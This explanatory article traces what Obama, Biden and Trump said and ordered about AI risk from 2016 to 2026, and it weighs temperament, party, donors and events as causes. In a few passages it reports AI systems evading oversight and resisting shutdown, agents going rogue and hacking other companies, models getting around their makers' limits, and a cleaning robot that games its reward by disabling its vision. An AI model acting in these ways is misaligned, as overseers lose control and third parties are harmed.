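# United States presidents on AI risk, from Obama's 2016 interviews to Trump's reversals of 2025 and 2026

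## The statements in outline and four explanations for the changes

Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Donald Trump have talked publicly about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and Biden and Trump have signed orders on how the federal government should handle it. In 2016 Obama spoke of AI mostly as a useful technology, with some worry about the values its makers put into it. In 2023 Biden told federal agencies to prepare for AI that might help amateurs make weapons or might escape human control. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and his administration spent the following year removing rules that it thought would slow American companies. In 2026 he partly reversed this approach by signing an order on early government access to the most capable models and, later, a voluntary safety accord with six companies.

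There are four possible explanations for the changes. One president may tolerate more risk than another, his party may want something different, or his donors may. The changes may also be a response to the technology, since AI in 2026 can do far more than AI in 2016. All four explanations can be partly true, and they are hard to separate because a change of president tends to coincide with a change of party, new donors and a newer generation of AI.

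| Date | Statement or act |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2016 | *Wired* magazine publishes a long interview with Obama about AI |
| 4 April 2023 | Biden tells a reporter that AI "could be" dangerous |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs executive order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 2024 | Trump, as a candidate, speaks of AI's dangers in interviews |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
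| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs order 14179, which makes "global AI dominance" federal policy |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance puts opportunity ahead of safety in a speech in Paris |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order against differing state laws on AI |
| May 2026 | Trump postpones an order on government review of advanced models |
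| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a lighter version of that order |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House announces deadlines for the accord: outside auditors by 31 December, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |

These are very different kinds of evidence. Obama's entry is a conversation from an issue of *Wired* that he guest-edited, and MIT News says its subjects ranged from cybersecurity and self-driving cars to *Star Trek*. His worry about values appears in the Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence*. Biden's answer of April 2023 is eight words long. The entry for May 2026 is about an order Trump did not sign, which the public knows about from reporters. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) gives the main difference between that version and the one he signed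 later, which is that the period for voluntary review shrank from 90 days to 30. The deadlines come from a White House statement, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### What an executive order is

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service (the non-partisan research staff of Congress), explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. The guide adds that an order stays in force after the president leaves office. His successor can cancel it for any reason by signing another order, without asking Congress or the courts, unless Congress has since written the policy into a statute.

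Presidents often use this freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. Each reversal came within a month of a new president from the other party taking office. The parties disagreed and orders are easy to undo, which is enough to explain the pattern without any new discovery about unions or a theory of the four presidents' personalities.

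Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order looks rather like that. The text in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official daily journal, includes the AI order in a list of orders on subjects from racial equity to the order of succession at the Department of Agriculture. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda. Revoking so many at once told the public very little about his view of any one of them. The order he signed three days after the revocation is better evidence, because AI was its only subject. It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

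The September 2026 accord is a one-page promise by companies, which Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It is not an order that a later president could revoke.

### Four risks under one name

Politicians who talk about "AI risk" can mean at least four things: lost jobs, bias and fraud, deliberate misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the AI. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers all four in different places. In the opening section, he warned that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, "displace and disempower workers", and endanger national security. Most of these harms were already familiar from earlier technologies.

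The stranger dangers are in the definitions, where Biden described a class of large, general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. For example, such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically against many targets, or evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". *Frontier models* is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models of a given time, and *catastrophic risk* means the chance of mass harm from AI, whether through misuse or loss of control.

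Experts classify the risks differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the scientific evidence for governments, has three categories, which the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) summarises as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These sort harms by whether somebody intended them, the system failed, or millions of people adopted the technology at once. This suits scientists, but it groups together risks that politicians treat separately. Ordinary crime and biological weapons are both malicious use. Loss of control is a malfunction, and so is a system giving misleading information, according to *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

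Loss of control is also the risk on which experts agree least. According to Inside Privacy's account of the same report, it could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. The report found early signs of such behaviour but concluded that systems were not yet very capable of it, and it noted that experts' estimates of the likelihood of losing control vary widely. By September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

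A president can be alarmed about one of these risks and relaxed about another without contradicting himself, so it matters which one he means, and often this is unclear. Before Biden gave his "could be" answer, the reporter had asked only whether AI was "dangerous", and Biden had just spoken about privacy, bias, disinformation, national security and the harm social media does to young people's mental health.

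Biden and Trump both opposed "bias" in AI, but they used the word for opposite complaints. Biden's order used it to mean discrimination against people who already lack equal opportunity. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", by which he meant the agendas of Biden's side.

### What each explanation predicts

A *personal risk attitude* is how much danger a leader is himself willing to accept for a possible gain. If this drives what presidents say about AI, each one should sound much the same whether he is campaigning or in office, and whether he is speaking to safety researchers or investors. His attitude should also show most clearly in unscripted remarks.

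Willingness to accept a danger is different from an estimate of how large the danger is. A cautious person will be calm about AI if his advisers have convinced him that the danger is tiny, and a gambler may find AI terrifying and want to build it anyway. A change of tone therefore counts against a stable attitude to risk only when it comes without new information. Trump's change between his 2024 candidacy and becoming president in January 2025 may be such a case, since AI did not become safer over those months.

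The party explanation attributes the changes to the president's *party coalition*, meaning the voters, interest groups, legislators and activists whose support his party depends on. It predicts that presidential statements reverse when the other party takes the White House, as they did over the union notices, and that the individual president matters little. Trump's habit of describing AI policy by reference to Biden fits this fairly well. In the December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described what he had revoked as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

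That order was an attempt at *preemption*, which is federal action to block or override state laws, and Trump's own coalition is divided over it. The *technology right*, made up of investors, founders and officials, wants AI built fast with little regulation. The *populist right* distrusts large technology companies and favours limits on AI. The party explanation predicts that a president will waver when his coalition is split like this. He might delay, sign something weaker and then describe it in terms that offend neither group. The White House's fact sheet for the order of June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, reads a bit like that. In it, Trump's staff announced a framework for giving the government early access to frontier models, stressed that the framework was voluntary, ruled out any compulsory licence, and contrasted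 it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

Donor influence is the explanation people turn to first, and it may be the hardest to establish. *Donor influence* means that the people who fund a leader's campaigns or causes change what he says or does. Rich people mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, so a president who takes money from technology executives and then helps technology companies may be doing what he would have done without the money. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), published the day after the plan appeared, collects praise for it from technology executives. The page is good evidence that the industry liked the plan, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom to support it.

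Better evidence for the donor explanation would be a reversal soon after a donor's call or cheque, especially if the party's own voters wanted the opposite. The voters' preference matters because the technology right supplies both activists and money, and when donors and voters want the same thing, the donor and party explanations predict the same behaviour.

If events caused the changes, a new capability or a bad incident should move leaders of both parties in the same direction at about the same time. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, largely explains the changes of 2026 this way. He points to advanced models that got around the limits their makers had set, and to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that it could have helped attackers break into sensitive systems.

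This is plausible, but the timing is uncertain. Klare quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI safeguards, as saying in February 2026 that politics had shifted in his favor because AI was becoming more capable. Anthropic didn't announce Mythos until April, so either the shift began before Mythos or Steinhauser was being hopeful. Klare also emphasizes a dispute that doesn't fit neatly into any of the four explanations. In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the defense secretary responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. An administration might want more control over AI companies simply because one of them had defied it, even if its view of AI's dangers hadn't changed.

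Events can also reduce caution. The Action Plan treats AI as a race, mainly against China, and anyone who sees it that way could take a Chinese advance as a reason to drop safeguards. The events explanation is of little use unless someone says beforehand which events should increase caution and which should reduce it.

The accord of September 2026 fits several explanations. The Reuters report in The Straits Times mentions the two companies' rogue agents, which fits the events explanation. It also mentions an election five weeks away and a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. These fit the party explanation, at least the version in which voters matter. The report also says that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc.,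 a *super PAC* aligned with Trump (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates). Perhaps the incidents explain why there was an accord and the donors explain why it was voluntary, but the coincidence of these facts in one week is not enough to establish that.

### Why public words are indirect evidence

People outside a president's circle can observe what he says about AI but not what he believes, and he speaks for a purpose. *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), by the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, argues that presidents and their staffs use opinion research to find the most attractive words for policies they have already chosen, a practice it calls "crafted talk". If that is right, a change in a president's language about AI may mean that he has changed his mind, or only that his staff has found more effective wording.

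Orders are further still from private belief, because the president seldom writes them. Richards describes the usual process, relying on a scholar's interviews with former officials. An official in an agency or the White House writes a first draft. The Office of Management and Budget circulates it to other interested agencies, which commonly takes at least three drafts and three rounds of comments. Government lawyers check it, and then it goes to the president with a memo on any remaining disagreements. The president's direct involvement in the drafting is "the exception rather than the rule". Orders for the first days of a term may even be drafted before the president takes office, because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the only practical way to sign an order on the first day is to have it ready in advance.

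So the wording of an order is evidence about an administration. The president decides whether to sign the order, refuse it or postpone it, which makes that decision more personal evidence, even though it contains no words. This is partly why the postponement of May 2026 is so useful as evidence.

Unscripted remarks are probably the closest thing to a president's own view, so they count for more than a prepared speech in judging the personal explanation. *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023) records both from Biden within a few minutes in April 2023. In his opening remarks, he spoke of opportunities and risks and of companies' duty to make products safe before release. When a reporter then asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be." The answer is less confident than the speech and sounds more like a man who had not made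 up his mind, but it could also be an experienced politician's reflex of avoiding a headline.

A president who speaks off script may also not be speaking freely. On the day of the accord, Trump took questions from reporters on the White House driveway for about half an hour, and the heads of the AI companies stood behind him the whole time.

### Three presidents and a few comparisons

Three presidents are far too few to test statistically whether those with more money from the technology industry spoke less about danger, holding party and year constant. The argument has to rest on timing and on a handful of comparisons, some much better than others.

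Obama and Biden belonged to the same party, and Biden had been Obama's vice president, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the *Wired* interview and Biden's order. Differences between the two presidents' positions are therefore more likely to come from the technology, or from the men themselves, than from party. The switch from Biden to Trump is the most dramatic, but it is about the least useful for explaining why presidents' positions changed, because the president, party, donors and advisers all changed together. Comparing Trump in 2024 with Trump in early 2025 is more useful, because the man and his party were the same while his job and advisers were new.

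The period from January 2025 to December 2026 may be the most useful for comparing the explanations. The president and the party in power stayed the same, while AI models became much more capable, their makers reported incidents and an election approached. A change of party control therefore cannot explain anything Trump did differently within those two years. A split inside his coalition, a donor's phone call or a frightening new model could. Choosing between them requires an almost day-by-day account of who did what in May and June 2026.

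## Long interviews: Obama in 2016

Obama's *Wired* conversation with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, is probably his most detailed discussion of AI as president. It took place in the Roosevelt Room of the White House in August 2016, according to Futurism's *Obama*, and *Wired* published it on 12 October. Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor-in-chief, moderated.

Much of what Obama said depends on a distinction between specialised AI, which does one kind of job, and general AI, which would be able to do whatever a person's mind can do. *Artificial Intelligence needs to embed human values and relationships* (Madanapalle, 2016) gives self-driving cars, digital assistants and search engines as examples of specialised AI. Obama thought specialised AI was already used in medicine, transport and the electricity supply. He said people overlooked it because their thinking about AI is "colored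 by popular culture" (Washington Examiner).

Obama described the popular scenario in which computers become smarter than people, conclude that people are not much use, and either drug them to keep them content or put them in the Matrix, the simulated world of the 1999 film. He said his impression from talking to his top science advisers was that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that", according to Dice's *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* (2016). He was commenting only on timing, not on whether the scenario was possible or whether he would be comfortable if it came closer. He still thought general AI worth discussing, because it "stretches our imaginations" and raises questions about choice and free will that also matter for specialised AI, according to ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* (2016).

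Obama took dangers that didn't require general intelligence more seriously. One of his examples was an algorithm sent to get nuclear codes, which would be a serious problem if it did that one job well, however bad it was at everything else. Uproxx reports that he saw the real danger as somebody manipulating the technology. He compared defence against such attacks to public health and the immune system, which suggests accepting that some attacks will always succeed rather than hoping to keep every attacker out. He also joked about keeping somebody near the power cord, which suggests he thought the danger from general intelligence was far away.

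Someone has to decide in advance whom a self-driving car should protect if it can't avoid a crash, and Obama wanted the public to ask who makes such moral choices. He expected AI to bring "enormous prosperity and opportunity" if people handled it properly, but he also said, "It could increase inequality. It could suppress wages."

Obama favoured a light touch on regulation early in a technology's life and more government involvement as it matures. This principle sets no dates, so someone who held it in 2016 could consistently ask for much stricter rules ten years later if he thought AI had matured enough.

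A long interview is better evidence of reasoning than a speech because readers can see where a belief comes from, and here Obama volunteered the source. But he also had unusual control over this interview, since as guest editor he picked Ito as his partner, according to MIT News. The magazine's editors also shaped what readers saw, because the version on the *Wired* website was condensed, as Madanapalle notes. Boston magazine's *President Obama Sat Down with MIT's Joi Ito for Wired* calls the interview a stop on his "lame-duck press tour". He could not run again, which removed the usual electoral reason for caution, although a departing president still has a reputation to protect. A president who chooses AI as a subject for a magazine is also likely to enjoy technology.

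### Pittsburgh, the next day

On 13 October Obama spoke at the White House Frontiers Conference, a meeting on science and technology at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In his speech (Obama (2016), *Remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference at Carnegie Mellon University*, American Presidency Project), he called himself a "science geek" and mentioned AI only as a good thing, although he had raised several worries about it in an interview published a day earlier. He praised Pittsburgh as the birthplace of advanced AI and robotics, and his audience for using AI "for the good of all of us". He directed his anger at politicians who deny climate science and cut research budgets.

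The transcript of a health panel he also joined that day, the Obama administration's *Remarks During a Panel Discussion at the White House Frontiers Conference* (2016), is more informative. He said that a "huge percentage" of Americans made their living by driving, often a pretty good one, and that driverless Uber cars would cause more trouble than the dispute between Uber and taxi owners had. His economists later counted about 3.7 million driving jobs, a few percent of the workforce.

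The moderator, the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, said hackers had stolen the records from his own government background check, and asked how patients could trust anyone with their genetic data. Obama answered that the dangers were "very real" but that people should not overstate them so much that they got in the way of a better health system, since a badly organised system would be just as easy to hack. This is a bit like his answer about the Matrix, where he also admits the danger but doesn't let it stop the work. It may be the best evidence from 2016 of a personal attitude to risk, because he was answering live and on a different subject.

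Obama didn't think the technology industry could regulate itself, though. He said chief executives sometimes came to give him advice on leadership, and that their suggestions would be terrific if all he had to do was produce an app without worrying about whether it had "unintended consequences". He wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to rethink how it regulates genetics, but he did not want to "blow up the FDA", because he thought somebody had to keep snake oil off the market.

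### What the advisers believed

On the day *Wired* published the interview, the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the opening letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, his chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. Holdren was surely one of the "top science advisers" Obama had in mind. Obama was passing on what his staff believed, so the interview and the report are not independent evidence.

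Their belief was reasonable for the time. The best system's error rate on a popular image recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. But each system did one thing, and decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little progress. The council said that it and the private-sector experts agreed that general AI was at least decades away.

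The experts were less united than that. In a footnote, the council said their estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Holdren and Smith's 20 years ended in 2036, and a researcher who gave even odds by 2040 could hardly think it very unlikely by then, unless he expected nearly all the progress in the last four years. The council had some reason to discount such answers, since one review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI about 20 years away. Still, Obama could have received a more worrying summary of the same evidence.

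The council's main conclusion was that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. The council said the government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the longer-term ones.

This argument is stronger than saying the danger is far away, because it would hold even if the experts were wrong about the date. It fails if the distant danger requires measures that present problems do not, such as testing models before release for the ability to help make weapons. No model had that ability in 2016. The council seems to have partly recognized this problem, because it recommended that officials watch for milestones of progress towards general AI and report them to senior leaders, and that companies warn the government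 when a milestone was near. It also noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

Researchers at the White House workshops suggested three kinds of milestone:

- a single system that handles broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that can do all of a person's housecleaning
- one method that does what previously required several different methods
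- *transfer learning*, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another, for example by learning to translate English into Spanish and then quickly picking up Chinese to French, or writing poems in Russian

Language models like ChatGPT can translate between many languages and write poems in them, all with the same method. Two of the three warning signs on the council's list had therefore appeared by the early 2020s, but the third, a housecleaning robot, had not. An official who took the 2016 recommendations literally would have had reason to reconsider the policy under any president.

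Obama's White House was relatively attentive to AI risk by the standards of 2016, and people who worked on the subject were pleased with the council's work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), mainly because the government had acknowledged the discussion and recommended research on long-term capabilities.

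One of its workshops was about safety and control. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke there, and the council quoted the paper at length. *Concrete Problems* uses a cleaning robot as its example. If its designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. If they tell it to move quickly, it might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases. These faults come from badly specified goals and can occur without malice or general intelligence. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, and ten years later he was one of the people Obama talked to about AI.

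### Jobs

Obama's staff treated jobs as the nearer problem. Earlier in 2016, Obama had said that many Americans earning $20 an hour or less would lose their jobs to AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial 'white male' intelligence* (2016). The figures behind such statements are in the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), published on 20 December. Its opening letter calls general AI within 20 years "unlikely", while the October letter called it "very unlikely". Holdren and Smith signed both letters, but a one-word difference is weak evidence that their view had changed.

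The White House economists cited estimates that AI threatened between 9% and 47% of jobs over the next decade or two. The higher figure comes from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who asked AI experts which occupations machines could replace. The lower one comes from researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), who looked at the tasks within each job. Most jobs include some task that a machine can't do, so few disappear entirely by this count. For comparison, the economists noted that about 6% of American jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, and slightly more appear.

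The economists were clearer about which workers automation would hurt. Using Frey and Osborne's method, they found that it would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31% of those paying $20 to $40, and 4% of those paying more. By the OECD's figures, 44% of workers without a high school diploma held jobs made up of highly automatable tasks, compared with 1% of workers with a bachelor's degree. The economists wrote that AI could not yet replicate creativity, judgment or general intelligence, and that these skills mostly belonged to educated people.

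In their detailed example, driving, they estimated the share of jobs in each occupation that self-driving vehicles could replace. School bus drivers also look after children, so they put that share at 30% to 40%, compared with 80% to 100% for drivers of heavy trucks. In total, they estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs could be threatened or substantially changed. They did not subtract any new jobs that the technology might create, and they warned that the change could take decades.

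Obama made automation a theme of his farewell speech in Chicago on 10 January 2017, published by the White House as *Farewell Address* (Obama, 2017). He said the next wave of economic disruption would come not from overseas but from a "relentless pace of automation" that was wiping out many decent middle-class jobs. In the same passage, quoted in WorkingNation's *President Obama*, he called for a "new social compact" including better education and stronger unions. He gave this prepared speech ten days before handing over to Trump, who had campaigned against foreign trade, so it was partly an argument with Trump. But Obama also raised his worry about wages in the interview and on the panel, so it is unlikely to have been only a speechwriter's idea.

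### What he said ten years later

By September 2026 Obama was much more worried. *Obama urges democrats to build AI plan before it's too late* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told a private Democratic fundraiser that rapid AI development by companies "can be dangerous" without stronger oversight. He was speaking with Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, according to a Ukrainian account, *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Obama wanted the party to make AI a central priority and to open a very public debate if it won back the House. He still believed that AI, properly controlled, would speed up the discovery of medicines. He had also offered to be a sounding board for the heads of AI companies, and had spoken to Amodei and to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

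He gave a fuller version the same month at Colgate University in New York State, when asked how democracies should respond to AI. InternetUA's *Компанії самі це не вирішать* (2026) reports the talk in Ukrainian. Obama said that people might be exaggerating the commercial benefits of AI, but not the technology itself. He thought AI was entering a phase of *recursive self-improvement*, in which models do a growing share of the work of making better models, so that progress becomes exponential. He would not rule out a superintelligence escaping human control.

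He was more concerned about dangers that were more likely. One was alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. A system told to maximise investment profits might cause a blackout if it calculated that this would help. Amodei's cleaning robot example illustrates the same problem. Another danger was misuse, such as someone using a powerful model to make smallpox from available components or to attack critical infrastructure. He also mentioned the jobs of junior lawyers, though in 2016 his economists had thought people like them were among the safest workers in the country.

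As in 2016, Obama ranked a robot uprising below dangers he found more realistic, called AI a tool and a machine, and was hopeful about what it could do for medicine. But he now thought that self-improving AI, which he had described in 2016 as "a reasonably long way away", was arriving, and that educated workers were also threatened.

### Temperament, advisers or technology

A fixed temperament could explain the similarities between Obama's answers in 2016 and 2026, but not why he became more worried. The answers are roughly what one would expect from someone with a steady, fairly optimistic attitude to risk who was told at first that the danger was remote and later that it was close.

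Obama himself said that his advisers were part of the reason for his early calm about AI. Their influence is hard to separate from that of the technology, since a president mostly learns what machines can do from the people who brief him. But the advisers had some choice in what to tell him. The forecasts they had ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and they passed on the more reassuring ones. By 2026 his sources included the heads of two companies building the most advanced models, who knew more about those models than any White House official had known in 2016 but also had products to sell.

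The party explanation also deserves some weight. If Obama had sounded alarmed about AI in 2016, people would have asked why his own administration was not doing more. In 2026 a Republican was in the White House, the midterm elections were less than two months away, and Obama was telling donors and Democrats what to campaign on. His office gave the press part of the fundraiser transcript, so he presumably wanted voters to hear it. The Colgate talk is harder to explain this way, because he volunteered that AI might be overrated commercially and that a runaway superintelligence was not his main worry. Neither point is much use in a campaign.

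Advances in AI best explain the change in Obama's warnings. By 2026 his example of threatened workers had shifted from truck drivers to lawyers, in line with what AI had learned to do. He had also long held that regulation should start light and increase later, which implied that he would eventually call for controls. As a Democrat out of office, he could do so without political risk, which may have made him blunter. But politicians have not all responded to better AI in the same way. On 13 September 2026, the day the press reported Obama's remarks to the donors, Trump was playing down the need to slow AI development, as Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports.

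## Speeches and aides' accounts: Biden's reported alarm

The evidence for Biden's views on AI is more scattered than Obama's interview. He spoke briefly about its dangers on at least eleven occasions between April 2023 and January 2025, and his aides told reporters how he had reacted to it. His remarks and their accounts mostly agree, but they differ slightly on which danger alarmed him most.

| Date | Occasion | Dangers Biden named |
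|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2023 | Meeting with his science advisers | Harm to society, the economy and national security; bias; disinformation; loss of privacy |
| 4 May 2023 | Visit to a meeting with company heads | "Enormous danger", unspecified |
| 1 June 2023 | Air Force Academy graduation | AI overtaking human thinking; changes in warfare |
| 8 June 2023 | News conference with the British prime minister | AI "getting out of hand"; machines thinking for themselves |
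| 20 June 2023 | Meeting with critics and researchers in San Francisco | Much the same list as on 4 April |
| 21 July 2023 | Announcement of the voluntary commitments | Threats to democracy and values; lost jobs |
| 19 September 2023 | United Nations | AI as a weapon of oppression; AI governing people |
| 30 October 2023 | Signing of his executive order | Weapons, hacking, deepfakes, fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to workers and teenagers |
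| 7 March 2024 | State of the Union address | Voice impersonation |
| 24 September 2024 | United Nations | Deepfakes, disinformation, new pathogens, bioweapons, use by dictators |
| 15 January 2025 | Farewell address | Threats to rights, privacy, work and national defence |

Biden often repeated himself. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delivered in San Francisco, he reused much of the wording he had used with his science advisers in April, including the warning about what social media had done. In June, July and October 2023, and at the United Nations in 2024, he used versions of the line that the next ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty. Politicians repeat themselves this way when they speak from briefing cards, so the repeated lines are better evidence of his staff's priorities than of his own.

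Biden made a less polished remark in May, when he dropped by Vice President Kamala Harris's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. He told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," and said he hoped they could "educate us", according to O'Brien and Boak in *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*. He did not say what the danger was. The official summary from the White House (2023) lists risks to safety, security, rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but it attributes the list to Biden and Harris together and doesn't quote him. The public knows his words from a video on his Twitter account, so his staff presumably approved of them.

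### Machines that think for themselves

Biden came closest to talking about loss of control in two remarks a week apart. On 1 June, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023), he told the graduates that new technologies such as AI could change the character of war. He then described meeting in his office with twelve leading AI scientists, a number he corrected to eight, which suggests he was speaking from memory. "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning," he said, and soon moved on to a new bomber.

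He went further on 8 June, in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). When a BBC reporter asked why he wouldn't make a full trade agreement with Britain, Biden talked about minerals and batteries, then raised AI, which another reporter had asked Sunak about a few minutes earlier. He said that the "very architects" of AI were worried about it getting out of hand and that it could do "great damage if it's not controlled". He said some industry leaders were concerned that a machine might begin to think for itself and no longer need programming. He admitted that this sounded like science fiction, and twice called the change "staggering".

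This was a layman's version of the worry. Language models already learn most of what they do from data rather than line-by-line programming, and researchers are more concerned that a model might pursue goals its makers didn't intend. But Biden raised the subject himself, in an answer about trade, so the passage is probably the best public evidence that it was on his mind. It is weaker evidence that he shared the fear, because both times he was repeating what other people had told him.

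In April Biden had said it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous, but by June he was talking about great damage. In between, he had met the company heads, and AI pioneers had published a warning, which Sunak mentioned at the news conference. Biden's job, party and donors had not changed, so new information is the most likely reason for his stronger language.

Biden still put climate change first. At the Air Force Academy he called it an existential threat, and a week later, beside Sunak, he called it the "single most consequential threat to humanity". In September, in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023), he described climate change as existential but said AI held "enormous potential and enormous peril". He would not have been alone in calling AI an existential threat too. According to *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection posted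 on the forum LessWrong, some leaders at that assembly talked specifically about existential risk from AI, and Israel and Britain wanted serious global action.

After June, loss of control almost disappears from Biden's speeches. He did tell the United Nations that people must govern the technology, "not the other way around", which might refer to loss of control or might just be a rhetorical phrase. At the signing ceremony in October, he seems to have started the same line and lost his way, speaking of a need to govern AI, "not—and there's no other way around it".

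Biden gave the fullest statement of his position in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023). He covered chemical, biological and nuclear risks, hackers, fake recordings, biased decisions about housing and jobs, and apps that keep teenagers on their phones. He did not mention AI that evades human control, although the order did. He also overstated the order's requirements, saying companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone used them, whereas the order required companies to report on those systems and share their test results.

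His later speeches were mostly about misuse. In January 2024 somebody used AI to fake his voice in automated phone calls, as Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations* (2024) reports. In his State of the Union address that March, he briefly asked Congress to harness AI's promise, protect people from its peril and "ban A.I. voice impersonation", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Pres. Biden calls upon Congress to ban AI voice impersonation* (2024). Banning one use of the technology was a small request from a president who had called AI staggering, but viewers could understand it immediately.

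Biden spoke in broader terms in September 2024, after ending his re-election campaign. In his *Address before the 79th United Nations General Assembly* (2024), he listed new pathogens and bioweapons among AI's risks, warned that AI could give dictators "more powerful shackles on the human spirit", and said there might be "no greater test of our leadership" in the years ahead than how countries dealt with AI. He also said that nobody knew all the answers.

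In his farewell address, five days before Trump returned to office, Biden partly attacked the people who owned AI technology. CBS News quotes his warning about a "tech industrial complex", which he modelled on Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military-industrial complex. *President Biden Uses Farewell Address to Warn of Rising Oligarchy* reports that he then said AI without safeguards could threaten Americans' rights, privacy and work, and how the country defends itself. He added that in the age of AI "the people must govern". By then he was worried about concentrated power as well as AI itself, and the incoming president had rich allies in the industry.

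### The voluntary commitments

In May the White House asked the four company heads to come back within a month with ideas for rules. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, worked with the companies on a document they could all accept, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on two interviews with him. On 21 July Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to it. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

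In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described what they had promised:

- to test their systems before release, assess the risks and publish the results
- to protect their models from cyberattack and share good practice on security
- to label AI-generated content, root out bias, strengthen privacy and shield children from harm
- to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

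No law required the companies to make these commitments. Some critics called them toothless, and officials replied that they had done what was possible in a month. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" but only "a promising step", and said that managing the risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight. He signed his executive order a little over three months later. He therefore treated the companies' promises as a stopgap, which matters for any comparison with Trump's voluntary accord of 2026.

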